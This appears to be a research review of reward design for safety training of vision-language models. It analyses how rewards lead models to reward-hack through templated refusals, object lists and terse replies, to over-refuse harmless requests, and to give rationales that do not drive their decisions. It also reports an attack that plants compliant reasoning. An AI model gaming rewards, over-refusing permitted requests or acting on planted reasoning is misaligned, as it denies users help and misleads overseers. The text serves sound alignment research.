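|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,145 | 294 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean | 415 | 234 | 0 |
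| Reinforcement learning, with ambiguous items | 401 | 245 | 260 |
| Test, clean | 239 | 81 | 0 |
| Test, with ambiguous items | 247 | 83 | 182 |

The same large model wrote a reference reply for each item: a normal answer for harmless requests, an answer with a brief safety note for ambiguous ones, and a short neutral refusal for harmful ones. The replies did not have to include a think section, and training capped them at 256 tokens. The only reasoning is therefore whatever explanation a reply contains.

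I am a little suspicious of the labels because the labelling model rated three quarters of the clean test items harmless, even though safety benchmarks consist largely of dangerous prompts. If it missed dangers that appear only when the image and request are considered together, as models often did in Palaskar and colleagues' tests, then both the reward and the evaluation penalize some correct refusals.

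### Three rewards for the same decision

The outcome-only reward scores the decision. The main text of the paper describes it as scoring output structure, but the appendix gives the formula, which pays for refusing or answering according to the risk label. A program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unable to". The keyword reward uses smaller payments for the decision, halves them, and adds a term for matching the reference reply:

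| Risk label | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Keyword: refuse | Keyword: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

All the rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, subtract 0.3 for heavy repetition, and add 0.1 to replies longer than five words.

Yao and colleagues made the outcome-only rewards asymmetric to encourage over-refusal. If a model gives a request probability $p$ of being harmful, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $6p > 3(1-p)$, or $p > 1/3$. In the clean training set 36% of the items are harmful, so a model that couldn't tell harmful items from harmless ones would get a slightly higher average reward by refusing everything (+0.12 per item) than by answering everything (−0.12).

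I doubt this fully explains the results, though. GRPO's standard normalisation within each prompt cancels the difference between a 6-point gap and a 3-point gap, so the update on each clean prompt favours the correct decision either way.

The length penalty may matter more. If all eight rollouts answer a harmless request, their decision scores tie, and the penalty of 0.01 per word determines nearly all of the advantages. The highest-scoring answer then has six words, the minimum for the bonus. A reward that appears to concern only the decision thus selects for terse, generic replies, which are close to templates.

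The keyword reward counteracts this by rewarding content. If $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, the keyword term is $3\sqrt{c}$. A reply that covers a quarter of the reference earns 1.5 points, which offsets the length penalty on 150 words. On harmless requests the reference is a real answer, so the term favours useful replies. On harmful requests the reference is a short refusal, so a stock refusal can earn the full 3 points. "Move the food to a ceramic bowl first, because metal can spark" would share few words with that refusal. It would also count as an answer, as it would under SafeGRPO's keyword test, and lose 1.25 points here.

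### What counts as hacking

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as the evaluation judge. It received the image, the request, the risk label, the reference reply and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply was hacking. Generic or irrelevant answers count, as do needless refusals, short templated refusals, and replies that are overly safe but unhelpful compared with the reference. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of replies that the judge puts in this category. On the clean test set, the rates were as follows, in percent:

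| Model size | Outcome-only | Keywords added | Visual evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Adding the keyword term lowered the rate by about 17 points in the two smaller models and by about 5 and 6 points in the larger ones. Using a larger model also helped, but was not enough on its own.

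A second judge prompt scored each reply from 0 to 10 alongside the reply from before reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's replies got worse, although the judge labelled only 18.3% as hacking. Many replies therefore got worse without becoming obvious templates, which is consistent with the pressure towards short answers. Under the keyword reward, its replies improved slightly on average, but 26.4% still got worse.

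The other main metric, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR), is the hacking rate among the test items on which the training reward scores the new reply above the old one:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(\text{new reply}) > r(\text{old reply})\big).$$

If NRFR exceeds RHR, the replies that the reward came to favor are worse than the average reply. On the clean data, NRFR exceeded RHR with the outcome-only and keyword rewards for the 2B and 32B models. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures.

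NRFR can't quite support that because it doesn't account for whether the old reply was also hacking. If the model refused to discuss the ceramic bowl in 20 words before training and in 8 words after, the outcome-only reward goes up by 0.12 and the refusal counts as newly rewarded, though the model was already making the same mistake. A model that starts refusing a harmless request it used to answer loses about 3 points under the outcome-only reward, so that failure can't enter NRFR unless the old answer was about 300 words long. New over-refusal therefore didn't push NRFR above RHR under that reward on clean data. The remaining candidates are poor short answers, empty refusals of harmful requests, and old mistakes in a shorter form.

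The ambiguous items raised RHR under every reward. At 2B it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the keyword reward. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward's design rather than the difficulty of the items. The outcome-only reward does favor refusing ambiguous requests, but the keyword reward favors answering them, and RHR rose by about the same amount under both, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the rise.

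### Paying for a list of objects

The evidence reward keeps the keyword reward and adds two terms meant to tie the reply to the picture. Before training, a model listed the visible objects, people and actions in each image, 19 of them on average. Let $E$ be that list and $C$ the reply's content words, meaning words of more than two letters that aren't common function words. The two terms are

$$e = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}}, \qquad h = 2.0 \times \frac{\text{content words found in neither the reference nor } E}{|C|},$$

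and the total reward gains $0.5e - 0.8h$.

If the reply to a harmless request names five of 19 listed objects, one word each, then $e = 1.5\sqrt{5/19} = 0.77$, which adds about 0.38 to the reward. The length penalty for the five extra words is 0.05. The increase is the same whether or not the objects are relevant to the question. Naming another object always raises the reward, since even the nineteenth adds about 0.02 and its length penalty is 0.01.

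The list also lowers the penalty for invented content. If 8 of a reply's 20 content words are unsupported, the penalty is 0.64. Adding five listed objects raises the total to 25 words and lowers the penalty to 0.51, so the model gains another 0.13 without removing anything false.

The effect on explanations may be worse. When a reply correctly refuses a harmful request, both terms shrink to 30% of their size, so that good refusals don't lose much for lacking evidence. Take the metal bowl and a stock refusal that matches the reference exactly, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Assume that "metal" is on the list of visible things, and compare two sentences that the model could add:

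| Added sentence | Evidence | Invented content | Length | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Microwave, bowl, food, plate, counter." | +0.12 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| "Metal can spark and start a fire." | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The reward counts "spark" and "fire" as fabricated because they describe a consequence that isn't visible in a photograph of a cold microwave. It therefore adds to the score for the useless list and subtracts from it for the reason. These amounts are small compared with the reward for the decision, but they determine the ranking in a group where every rollout refuses.

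A few design changes would help. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to name emotions in its own words, encountered the same behaviour. Its word-matching reward ignored synonyms, so predicting more words raised the chance of a match without penalty. One of its remedies is that when the prediction is longer than the reference, the reward is multiplied by the reference length divided by the prediction length. The judge that Xu and colleagues use requires the reply to explain the risk, so a bare list doesn't earn the reward. A reward for boxes is also harder to earn by listing, because the coordinates have to fit the picture.

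### How strong the evidence against the evidence reward is

The evidence reward produced more hacking than the keyword reward at all four sizes, by 2.2, 3.4, 2.7 and 2.2 points, or 7 to 11 replies out of 320 test items. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so every gap is roughly one standard error or less. If the comparisons were independent, all four gaps would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. They aren't fully independent, because they share test items, references and a judge.

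The ambiguous items offer better support. On those 512 items, the 2B model's rate was 36.7% with the evidence reward and 30.6% with the keyword reward, a gap of about two standard errors. I think the evidence reward probably did some harm, mostly because the arithmetic above predicts it, but the clean results alone would not establish that.

Yao and colleagues go further and argue that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the checker is. They compare the keyword check with a reward in which Qwen3-VL-235B is given the image and rates the reply as grounded (+2.0), partially grounded (+0.5) or not grounded (−2.0), again at half weight. With this judge, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But they used the keyword check on safety questions and the judge on questions about charts, so the difference in results could come from either the checker or the task. Running the judge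 on the safety questions, or the keyword check on the chart questions, would separate the two effects.

The same model graded grounding during chart training and measured hacking afterwards, so some of the 1.5-point improvement could come from the trained model learning what the grader scores highly.

Using the judge on safety questions would also require a change, because refusals skip it in training and get a grounding score of 0. The judge's prompt has a sensible rule that a refusal can count as grounded if it gives visible content as its reason, but not if it is a template that merely names objects in the image. In training, though, "I cannot help, because the bowl is metal" would earn no more for its grounding than a stock refusal.

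The measure of hacking, RHR, relies on a judge that no human graders checked at scale, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect the rates. The judge's reference for every harmful item is a short refusal, so it has little basis for flagging a templated refusal. RHR mostly measures how the model treats harmless requests, and it would miss a model whose correct refusals were all the same sentence.

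### One refusal phrase worth five points

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded a template directly. A reply consisting of the phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whatever the image and request. Replies with "sorry" or "cannot" but not the exact phrase earned 1 point, and everything else earned −1. Replies over 15 words lost half a point for every five additional words. (The main text mentions only the 5 and the −1. The middle tier in the appendix matters, because it gives a model that has never produced the exact phrase a path towards it.)

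They trained on 500 examples and tested on another 500 with three algorithms. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO changes how training limits each update. The hacking rates were:

- GRPO stayed between 48% and 53% across the sizes.
- RLOO stayed at 67% to 68%.
- DAPO fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

The template spreads more slowly under GRPO than under RLOO because GRPO's normalisation shrinks large advantages. If one of eight rollouts produces the phrase and the rest earn −1, RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it 2.65. The same normalisation inflates a tiny bonus in an otherwise tied group.

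RLOO's nearly constant hacking rate looks like a ceiling. The phrase is an acceptable reply to a harmful request, so a model that gave it to every prompt would have a hacking rate close to the share of harmless prompts in the test, not 100%. Training damaged replies to harmless requests the most. At 8B, 86.1% of RLOO's replies to these requests and 73.9% of DAPO's were worse than before training.

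The test shows that two passes over 500 examples are enough to make a VLM answer many inputs with the same sentence when a reward favours that sentence. No developer would deploy this reward, and the test provides little evidence about how often ordinary rewards lead to templates.

### Templates that no reward asks for

A reward can produce templated reasoning without favoring any particular phrase. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes large sets of outputs that receive the same reward, in which a lucky fabrication scores as high as careful deduction. Within such a set, something other than the reward determines which text the model keeps producing. For multimodal models, the survey lists guessing from language alone, without using the image, as a main pattern, which *PerPO* (2025) calls image-unconditional reward hacking.

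Wang and colleagues measured one possible cause of templated reasoning, the drift penalty and entropy bonus that stay active when rewards tie. They sorted training prompts by how much rewards varied among the responses to each prompt. The part of the update that comes from the task grew with that variation, while the part that comes from these two terms was the same for every prompt. Dropping the prompts with the least reward variation made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance. Safety verdicts often tie, so safety training should be especially prone to this problem, although Wang and colleagues did not test it there.

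Direct measurements of rationale variety after safety reinforcement learning are scarce, and the closest ones come from text models. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safety prompts with a reward model. They then looked at words that mark second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and measured the model's uncertainty there as entropy:

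| Model | Unsafe prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Jia and colleagues interpret the drop in uncertainty on unsafe prompts as a good sign because the model stops exploring harmful directions. The model did become safer, with its score on the AttaQ benchmark rising from 0.37 to 0.78. But a model that had learned a single stock way of reaching a refusal would show the same drop in uncertainty. The figures for all three models were also measured on reasoning written by the untrained model, so they don't describe the text that the trained model writes itself. They measure uncertainty within an input, so the retrieval test would be needed to show whether the new reasoning still depends on the request.

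*GSPR* (2025) trains a text guard model with GRPO. When only the outcome was rewarded, the model's reasoning sometimes repeated itself or switched language. After the developers added rules against both, the reasoning was still long and redundant, so they halved the format reward for lengthy outputs. The paper gives no figures for these problems.

The best numbers on what a verdict reward does to written reasoning come from Netflix. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained models to check text against the company's safety and quality guidelines. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on judging whether user queries are sensitive:

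| Reward | F1 | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.805 | about 300 |
| Correct label | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Correct label, plus a bonus for length | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Correct label, minus a penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Correct label, plus a bonus for length only when the label is correct | 0.851 | about 980 |

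When only the label was rewarded, the model shortened its reasoning and ended up with the same accuracy as when it answered without reasoning (0.748). The unconditional length bonus produced nonsense up to the maximum length. The target length produced the clearest case of templated reasoning in the table, with fluent filler followed by a guess. Making the bonus depend on a correct label fixed both problems, though the formula doesn't account for the content of the extra text.

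This collapse isn't universal. Mistral-7B improved on all four of the company's tasks with the label reward alone, and Qwen2.5-7B improved on one. Shorter reasoning also isn't necessarily templated, and Dong and colleagues didn't measure how much the wording varied between inputs. The clearest figure for that variation comes from machine translation, where *Translation with Thought* (2026) found that pure reinforcement learning produced reasoning with an average similarity of 0.89 between texts, compared with 0.51 for a method designed to prevent templating.

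### What a stock phrase does to decisions

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether templates matter for the decision itself. They fine-tuned text models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety responses were written. Then they measured how often the models answered harmless questions that look dangerous ("How do I blow up a balloon?") and how often they helped with harmful ones. The harmful figures here come from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, and all are in percent:

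| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answered | Mistral-7B, harmless answered | Mistral-7B, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 40 | 2 | 52 | 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 46 | 2 | 55 | 1 |
| Reasons only | 65 | 6 | 76 | 6 |
| Reasons in general terms | 63 | 2 | 75 | 3 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 75 | 5 | 84 | 8 |

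Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless questions the models answered by about 25 points. Reasons that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") did 9 to 12 points better than reasons that would fit any request ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal"). Kim and Kim's explanation is that the models attach a stock phrase to surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up", because the phrase contains nothing about the request's meaning.

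The improvement came with a rise of a few points in compliance with harmful requests. The study also used supervised fine-tuning on text, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning with images. They do suggest a simple change to Yao and colleagues' experiment. Its references for harmful requests are short neutral refusals, so the keyword reward encourages the model to reproduce the kind of response that made Kim and Kim's models refuse most. Rewriting those references to name the hazard in each picture, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the remaining hacking comes from the reference text.

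## Whether the decision follows from the rationale

A model could learn to refuse any request containing the word "microwave", much as Kim and Kim's text models seemed to react to "blow up". The word would then settle the decision before the model wrote anything. If training also rewarded good reasoning, the model would write that the bowl in the picture is metal and that metal can spark, and then refuse. The rationale would be true, but it would not have affected the decision. If the picture showed a ceramic bowl, the model would still refuse and give a different rationale.

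Three relations between a rationale and an action are easy to confuse here. They are in agreement if the action matches the rationale's conclusion. The rationale gives support to the action if its stated reasons are true and justify the action. The action has dependence on the rationale if changing the reasoning would change the action. These are some possible outputs for the metal bowl:

| Rationale | Action | Agreement | Support | Dependence |
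|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bowl is metal and can spark, so I should refuse" (the model refuses all microwave requests) | refuses | yes | yes | no |
| The same words (the model would have complied after writing "ceramic") | refuses | yes | yes | yes |
| "This is a kitchen, so I should refuse" (the model acts on whatever it concludes) | refuses | yes | no | yes |
| "The bowl is metal and can spark, so I should refuse" | explains how to heat it | no | no | unclear |

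The first two outputs are identical, so any reward computed from the output alone gives them the same score. The difference appears only if someone changes the reasoning and reruns the model.

### What a reward can enforce

SafeGRPO's behaviour reward enforces agreement between the rationale and the decision by checking the reply against the joint risk label. SaFeR-VLM also enforces agreement, by penalising contradictions. Its penalties for vague or invented evidence partly check whether the rationale supports the decision, to the extent that the judge model reads the picture correctly. Rewards for hazard terms and bounding boxes check individual reasons. None of these rewards tests whether the decision depends on the rationale.

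A reward for agreement can still indirectly make the reply depend on the written conclusion. All the rollouts in a GRPO group share the same picture and request. If half of them conclude "safe" and comply while the other half conclude "unsafe" and refuse, the conclusion is probably influencing the reply, because little else differs between them. Once every rollout concludes "unsafe" and refuses, the group provides no evidence of what the model would do after writing "safe".

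SafeGRPO doesn't provide even this indirect pressure on a single prompt. A wrong joint label earns 0 whatever the reply, so the model gains nothing by acting on that label. Rewarding agreement between the label and the reply, even when the label is wrong, would provide the pressure, but it would also reward a model for calling the metal bowl safe and then explaining how to heat it.

### How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

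Training can make a model more accurate while making its reasoning and answers less consistent with each other. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) tracked a VLM learning spatial reasoning over 1,000 training steps. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of outputs whose reasoning and answer were inconsistent rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. When training included a consistency constraint, accuracy reached 67.2% and inconsistency fell to 1.7%.

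*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) gives an example of a decision that contradicts its rationale. The model has to judge whether an image persuades people to keep flammable items away from a gas stove. After GRPO that rewarded only the answer, the model wrote a rationale for why the image was persuasive but answered "No", which was correct. Of 21 such inconsistent outputs, 17 had the right answer and so lost no reward.

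In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. They collected about 719,000 outputs from the early, middle and late stages of GRPO training and had GPT-5 compare the conclusion in the think tags with the answer. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. Like Li and colleagues, they found it was more common on puzzles than on perception tasks.

They then trained a small text classifier to score whether the reasoning leads to the answer, and added its score as a reward. As in SafeCap, they normalised this reward separately from the task reward. The results include these, in percent:

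| Model and test | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CORA | Inconsistent, GRPO | Inconsistent, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial questions | 77.75 | 78.24 | 8.08 | 7.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, puzzles | 76.10 | 76.60 | 16.29 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, puzzles | 77.00 | 81.95 | 30.21 | 5.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, puzzles | 51.10 | 63.35 | 100 | 99.90 |

Consistency improved a lot on puzzles for the 7B models, but it is only loosely linked to accuracy. The 2B model's accuracy rose 12 points while its outputs remained almost entirely inconsistent. Cao and colleagues also count an output as inconsistent if its reasoning reaches no conclusion, which probably explains the 2B result, since Li and colleagues saw trivial reasoning from the same model. The classifier doesn't receive the image, so it would accept a false account of the bowl as long as the answer followed from it.

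Agreement may be easier to achieve for refusals than for these tasks. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on how likely a text model's answer is to break a rule. On a toxicity task, when the reasoning decided to refuse, the answer was certified as risky in only 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for another. On secure coding, when the draft code in the reasoning was safe, the figures were 22% and 49%. A decision to refuse is perhaps easier to carry into the answer than the details of a program. The test covered only ten prompts per task.

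### MOCC-R1: discounting a reply that ignores its plan

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, train an 8B VLM to write a counsellor's next reply in a recorded therapy session. The model first describes the client's state, then chooses a counselling principle and an action, and then replies. A judge model gives one score, $P$, for whether the session supports the description and the plan fits it, and another, $E$, for whether the reply carries out the plan. Each score is 1, 0.6, 0.3 or 0. With $O$ for the quality of the reply, the reward is

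$$r = O\,\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,C\big], \qquad C = \min(P, E), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Taking the minimum prevents a good plan from compensating for a reply that doesn't follow it. A fully consistent reply receives all of its outcome reward, and a completely inconsistent one receives half.

Zheng and colleagues multiply rather than add a bonus because a bonus could over-reward a coherent but poor reply. Suppose one reply has $O = 0.8$ and $C = 0.3$, and another has $O = 0.4$ and $C = 1$. Their formula gives 0.52 and 0.40, so the better reply scores higher. A plain average of $O$ and $C$ would give 0.55 and 0.70, so the weaker reply would score higher. A failed safety check sets $O$ to 0, so a perfectly coherent reply that failed it gets 0 from their formula but would get 0.5 from the average.

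The consistency reward cut the share of inconsistent outputs to 11.82%, from 43.28% with GRPO on the outcome reward alone. Most of the improvement came from an increase in replies that carried out their plans, from 59.92% to 89.00%. GPT-5.5 graded the outputs, and a different model was the judge in training. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared 300 pairs of outputs. They preferred MOCC-R1's for consistency in 75.7% of comparisons and the baseline's in 11.7%, and they found MOCC-R1's more helpful by a similar margin.

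In the ablation, writing a plan seems to have hurt until training made the model follow it, and then helped only slightly. The replies' overlap with the real counsellor's words (ROUGE-L) was 13.86 for a model trained to reply without written reasoning, 11.58 with reasoning and the outcome reward alone, and 14.20 once the consistency reward was added. The comparison isn't exact, because the models without reasoning also trained on more data at each stage. The main ablation has no additive version of the reward, so the case for multiplying rests on argument rather than a test.

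Zheng and colleagues state that their consistency score doesn't show that the written reasoning causes the reply. A model could settle on a reply first and then write reasoning that fits it.

### Rewarding reasons that are true

The most direct evidence on support comes from Wang and colleagues' study of guard models for memes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with standard GRPO and with a method called TCG-RL, which adds a reward for the share of visual facts in the rationale that a verifier can confirm in the image. TCG-RL also lets the model crop and rotate the image, and pays a bonus when the rationale is better grounded than one written without these tools. Averaged over their four datasets, the results were:

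| Training | Accuracy | Visual facts confirmed | Score for correct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Standard GRPO | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| TCG-RL without the tool bonus | 72.3 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| TCG-RL | 74.4 | 96.3 | 81.0 |

Standard GRPO improved the verdicts but not the reasons. With TCG-RL, both improved, and accuracy was 4 points higher than with standard GRPO. Some of that improvement may come from the tools. The near-perfect grounding score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training rewarded the same measure and a model can raise it by making fewer claims. The score for correct reasons is better evidence because the reward didn't include it, but it improved much less over the untrained model.

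Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that existing ways of aligning reasoning with action in robot and driving models are necessary but insufficient, because the reasoning steps may be ungrounded or disconnected from one another. They trained a driving model with a critic that scores grounding and coherence between steps, and report 4% better faithfulness than the leading alignment method. They describe the critic as a behavioural surrogate for faithfulness. It measures support, meaning how well the reasoning fits the scene and is coherent, but doesn't test whether the action depends on the reasoning.

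### Changing the picture

The bowl swap that tests for templated reasoning would also reveal the model that reacts to the word "microwave", if developers check the decision as well as the rationale. HomeGuard's matched image pairs make this swap possible.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, built 60 such pairs of pictures for questions like "Can I swim here now?" and had three VLMs answer "Yes" for safe or "No" for unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got both pictures right in 25 pairs, InternVL3-8B in 15 and Gemma-3-12B in 25. Random guessing would get 15 on average. The models wrote no rationales and hadn't been trained with rationale rewards, so these results are only a baseline.

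The experiment also shows that the story about the word "microwave" is mechanically plausible. A linear readout of the models' internal state at the last word of the input predicted their verdicts with 88% to 97% accuracy, including many verdicts that were wrong. A VLM can therefore have a settled safety verdict before it writes a word, at least when the prompt demands an immediate answer.

Swapping the picture tests whether the decision depends on the picture, but it can't show whether the model used its rationale to decide. A model might refuse because of what it sees in the picture and write a rationale that has no effect on the decision.

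*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) links picture edits to explanations. Its authors removed one object from the image in each of about 5,300 examples and measured how far the answer probabilities of eight VLMs moved. They then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the object more often when its removal mattered more. The correlation was weak, and weaker still when the model reasoned before answering:

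| Test | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures (A-OKVQA) | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| Does the picture support a statement? (SNLI-VE) | 0.129 | 0.264 |

Explanations written after the answer scored higher for every model on both tests. They can't have caused the answer, but they showed more accurately what had influenced it. A rationale can therefore be informative about a decision that doesn't depend on it. The tasks weren't about safety, and human checkers judged about 88% of the edits and their descriptions correct.

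### Changing the rationale

To test dependence on the rationale itself, researchers have to edit it and let the model finish. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this with VLMs that zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. They either inserted mistakes into the written reasoning or replaced each zoomed crop with one from the wrong place. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had trained with rewards that, in Liu and colleagues' analysis, encourage zooming without checking what the crop shows. The third model trained with Liu and colleagues' own reward, which pays a bonus if a judge model can answer the question from the crops alone, and a larger bonus for smaller crops. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, on V* Bench, a test of finding small details:

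| Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.80 | −3.66 |

The answers depended far more on the text than on the crops. Rewarding useful crops increased the dependence on them only slightly, and on the 4K images of a second benchmark the effect of wrong crops was only −0.63. The models still had the full image, so they may have used it to recover from a bad crop. Even so, the result is a concern for Fine-Grained RLAIF, which also rewards zooming, because a model can be rewarded for finding the right region and then answer without using it.

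The ability to recover complicates edits to the text as well. If someone changes "metal" to "ceramic" in the rationale while the picture still shows metal, a model that refuses anyway may be ignoring its reasoning or correcting it. Crossing both pictures with both rationales separates more of the possibilities:

| Picture | Rationale | Refuses all microwave requests | Follows only the picture | Follows only the rationale |
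|---|---|---|---|---|
| metal | "metal, can spark" | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| metal | "ceramic, fine" | refuses | refuses | complies |
| ceramic | "metal, can spark" | refuses | complies | refuses |
| ceramic | "ceramic, fine" | refuses | complies | complies |

The two middle rows show what drives the decision. I found no study that edits the rationale and then measures the safety decision in a VLM trained with rationale rewards. The rationales in SafeGRPO, SaFeR-VLM and HomeGuard may all drive the decisions, but the published results would look much the same if the rationales had no effect.

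There is good evidence that reasoning affects refusals in text models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five rationales for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and five replies for each rationale. If the rationale didn't matter, replies that share a rationale would vary as much as replies that don't. In all four models, they varied substantially less. On many prompts, though, the models refused regardless of the rationale, so those prompts provide no evidence of dependence.

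A model's decision can depend on the wording of its reasoning rather than on any reason it states. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed only the first sentence of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When the sentence began by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, the model complied almost every time (an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1). When it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, the score was 0.00. A rationale can therefore pass an editing test even when its argument doesn't determine the decision.

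### Leaving the rationale ungraded

Some developers reward only the answer, and the best-known example is OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024). As Yamaguchi and colleagues outline it, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to recall written safety policies and reason over them, and reinforcement learning then uses a judge model that takes safety into account. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that reward the answer for complying with the rules.

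This design needs no annotated hazards or boxes, and it leaves the model free to find whatever reasoning leads to good answers. Grading visible reasoning can also make it less informative, because the model may learn to write what the grader rewards instead of what influenced its decision. An ungraded rationale can still affect the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. Its refusals became nearly deterministic once they fixed the rationale, though this is partly because it refused most prompts anyway.

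The main objection is that a model can learn to give safe answers without learning what makes them safe. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three text models by showing each model a prompt and an answer and having it judge whether the answer was safe. These are F1 scores, for which random guessing gets 60 to 64:

| Model | Before training | Imitating safe reasoning (STAR-1) | Answer-only GRPO | Trained to check answers |
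|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| 8B | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| 14B | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

Answer-only GRPO made the models' own replies much safer but hardly changed their ability to recognise unsafe ones. The last column shows SInternal, Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses supervised fine-tuning on critiques of the model's own answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote those critiques and also supplied the correct labels for this test, so the test favours SInternal.

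More importantly, learning to check answers made the models' replies safer. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the 14B model's rate of harmful replies fell from 44.4% to 6.8% with SInternal, compared with 18.4% with STAR-1. When SInternal used only the safe or unsafe judgements, without the written critiques, the rate was 22.4%. The critiques therefore accounted for much of the improvement, although the model learned from them as examples and not through a reward.

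Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward that ignores the reasoning. A reply to a harmful prompt earns 1 if it is safe, and a reply to a harmless prompt earns 1 if it is safe and not a refusal. This reward worked better when training started from SInternal, which had already learned to explain what makes an answer unsafe. The 14B model's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell to 0.4%, against 4.4% when GRPO started from the original model. Both versions answered 99.2% of the harmless prompts on a test of over-refusal.

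Their results also show a drawback of making the decision depend on the rationale. One of their benchmarks, HCoT, attacks reasoning models by planting reasoning that favours compliance. The attack still succeeded 94% to 96% of the time after answer-only GRPO from the original models, and 38% to 64% of the time when training started from SInternal. A model that acts on its written reasoning will also act on reasoning that an attacker supplies, unless it checks that reasoning against something else. In the microwave example, the model would need to look at the bowl again.
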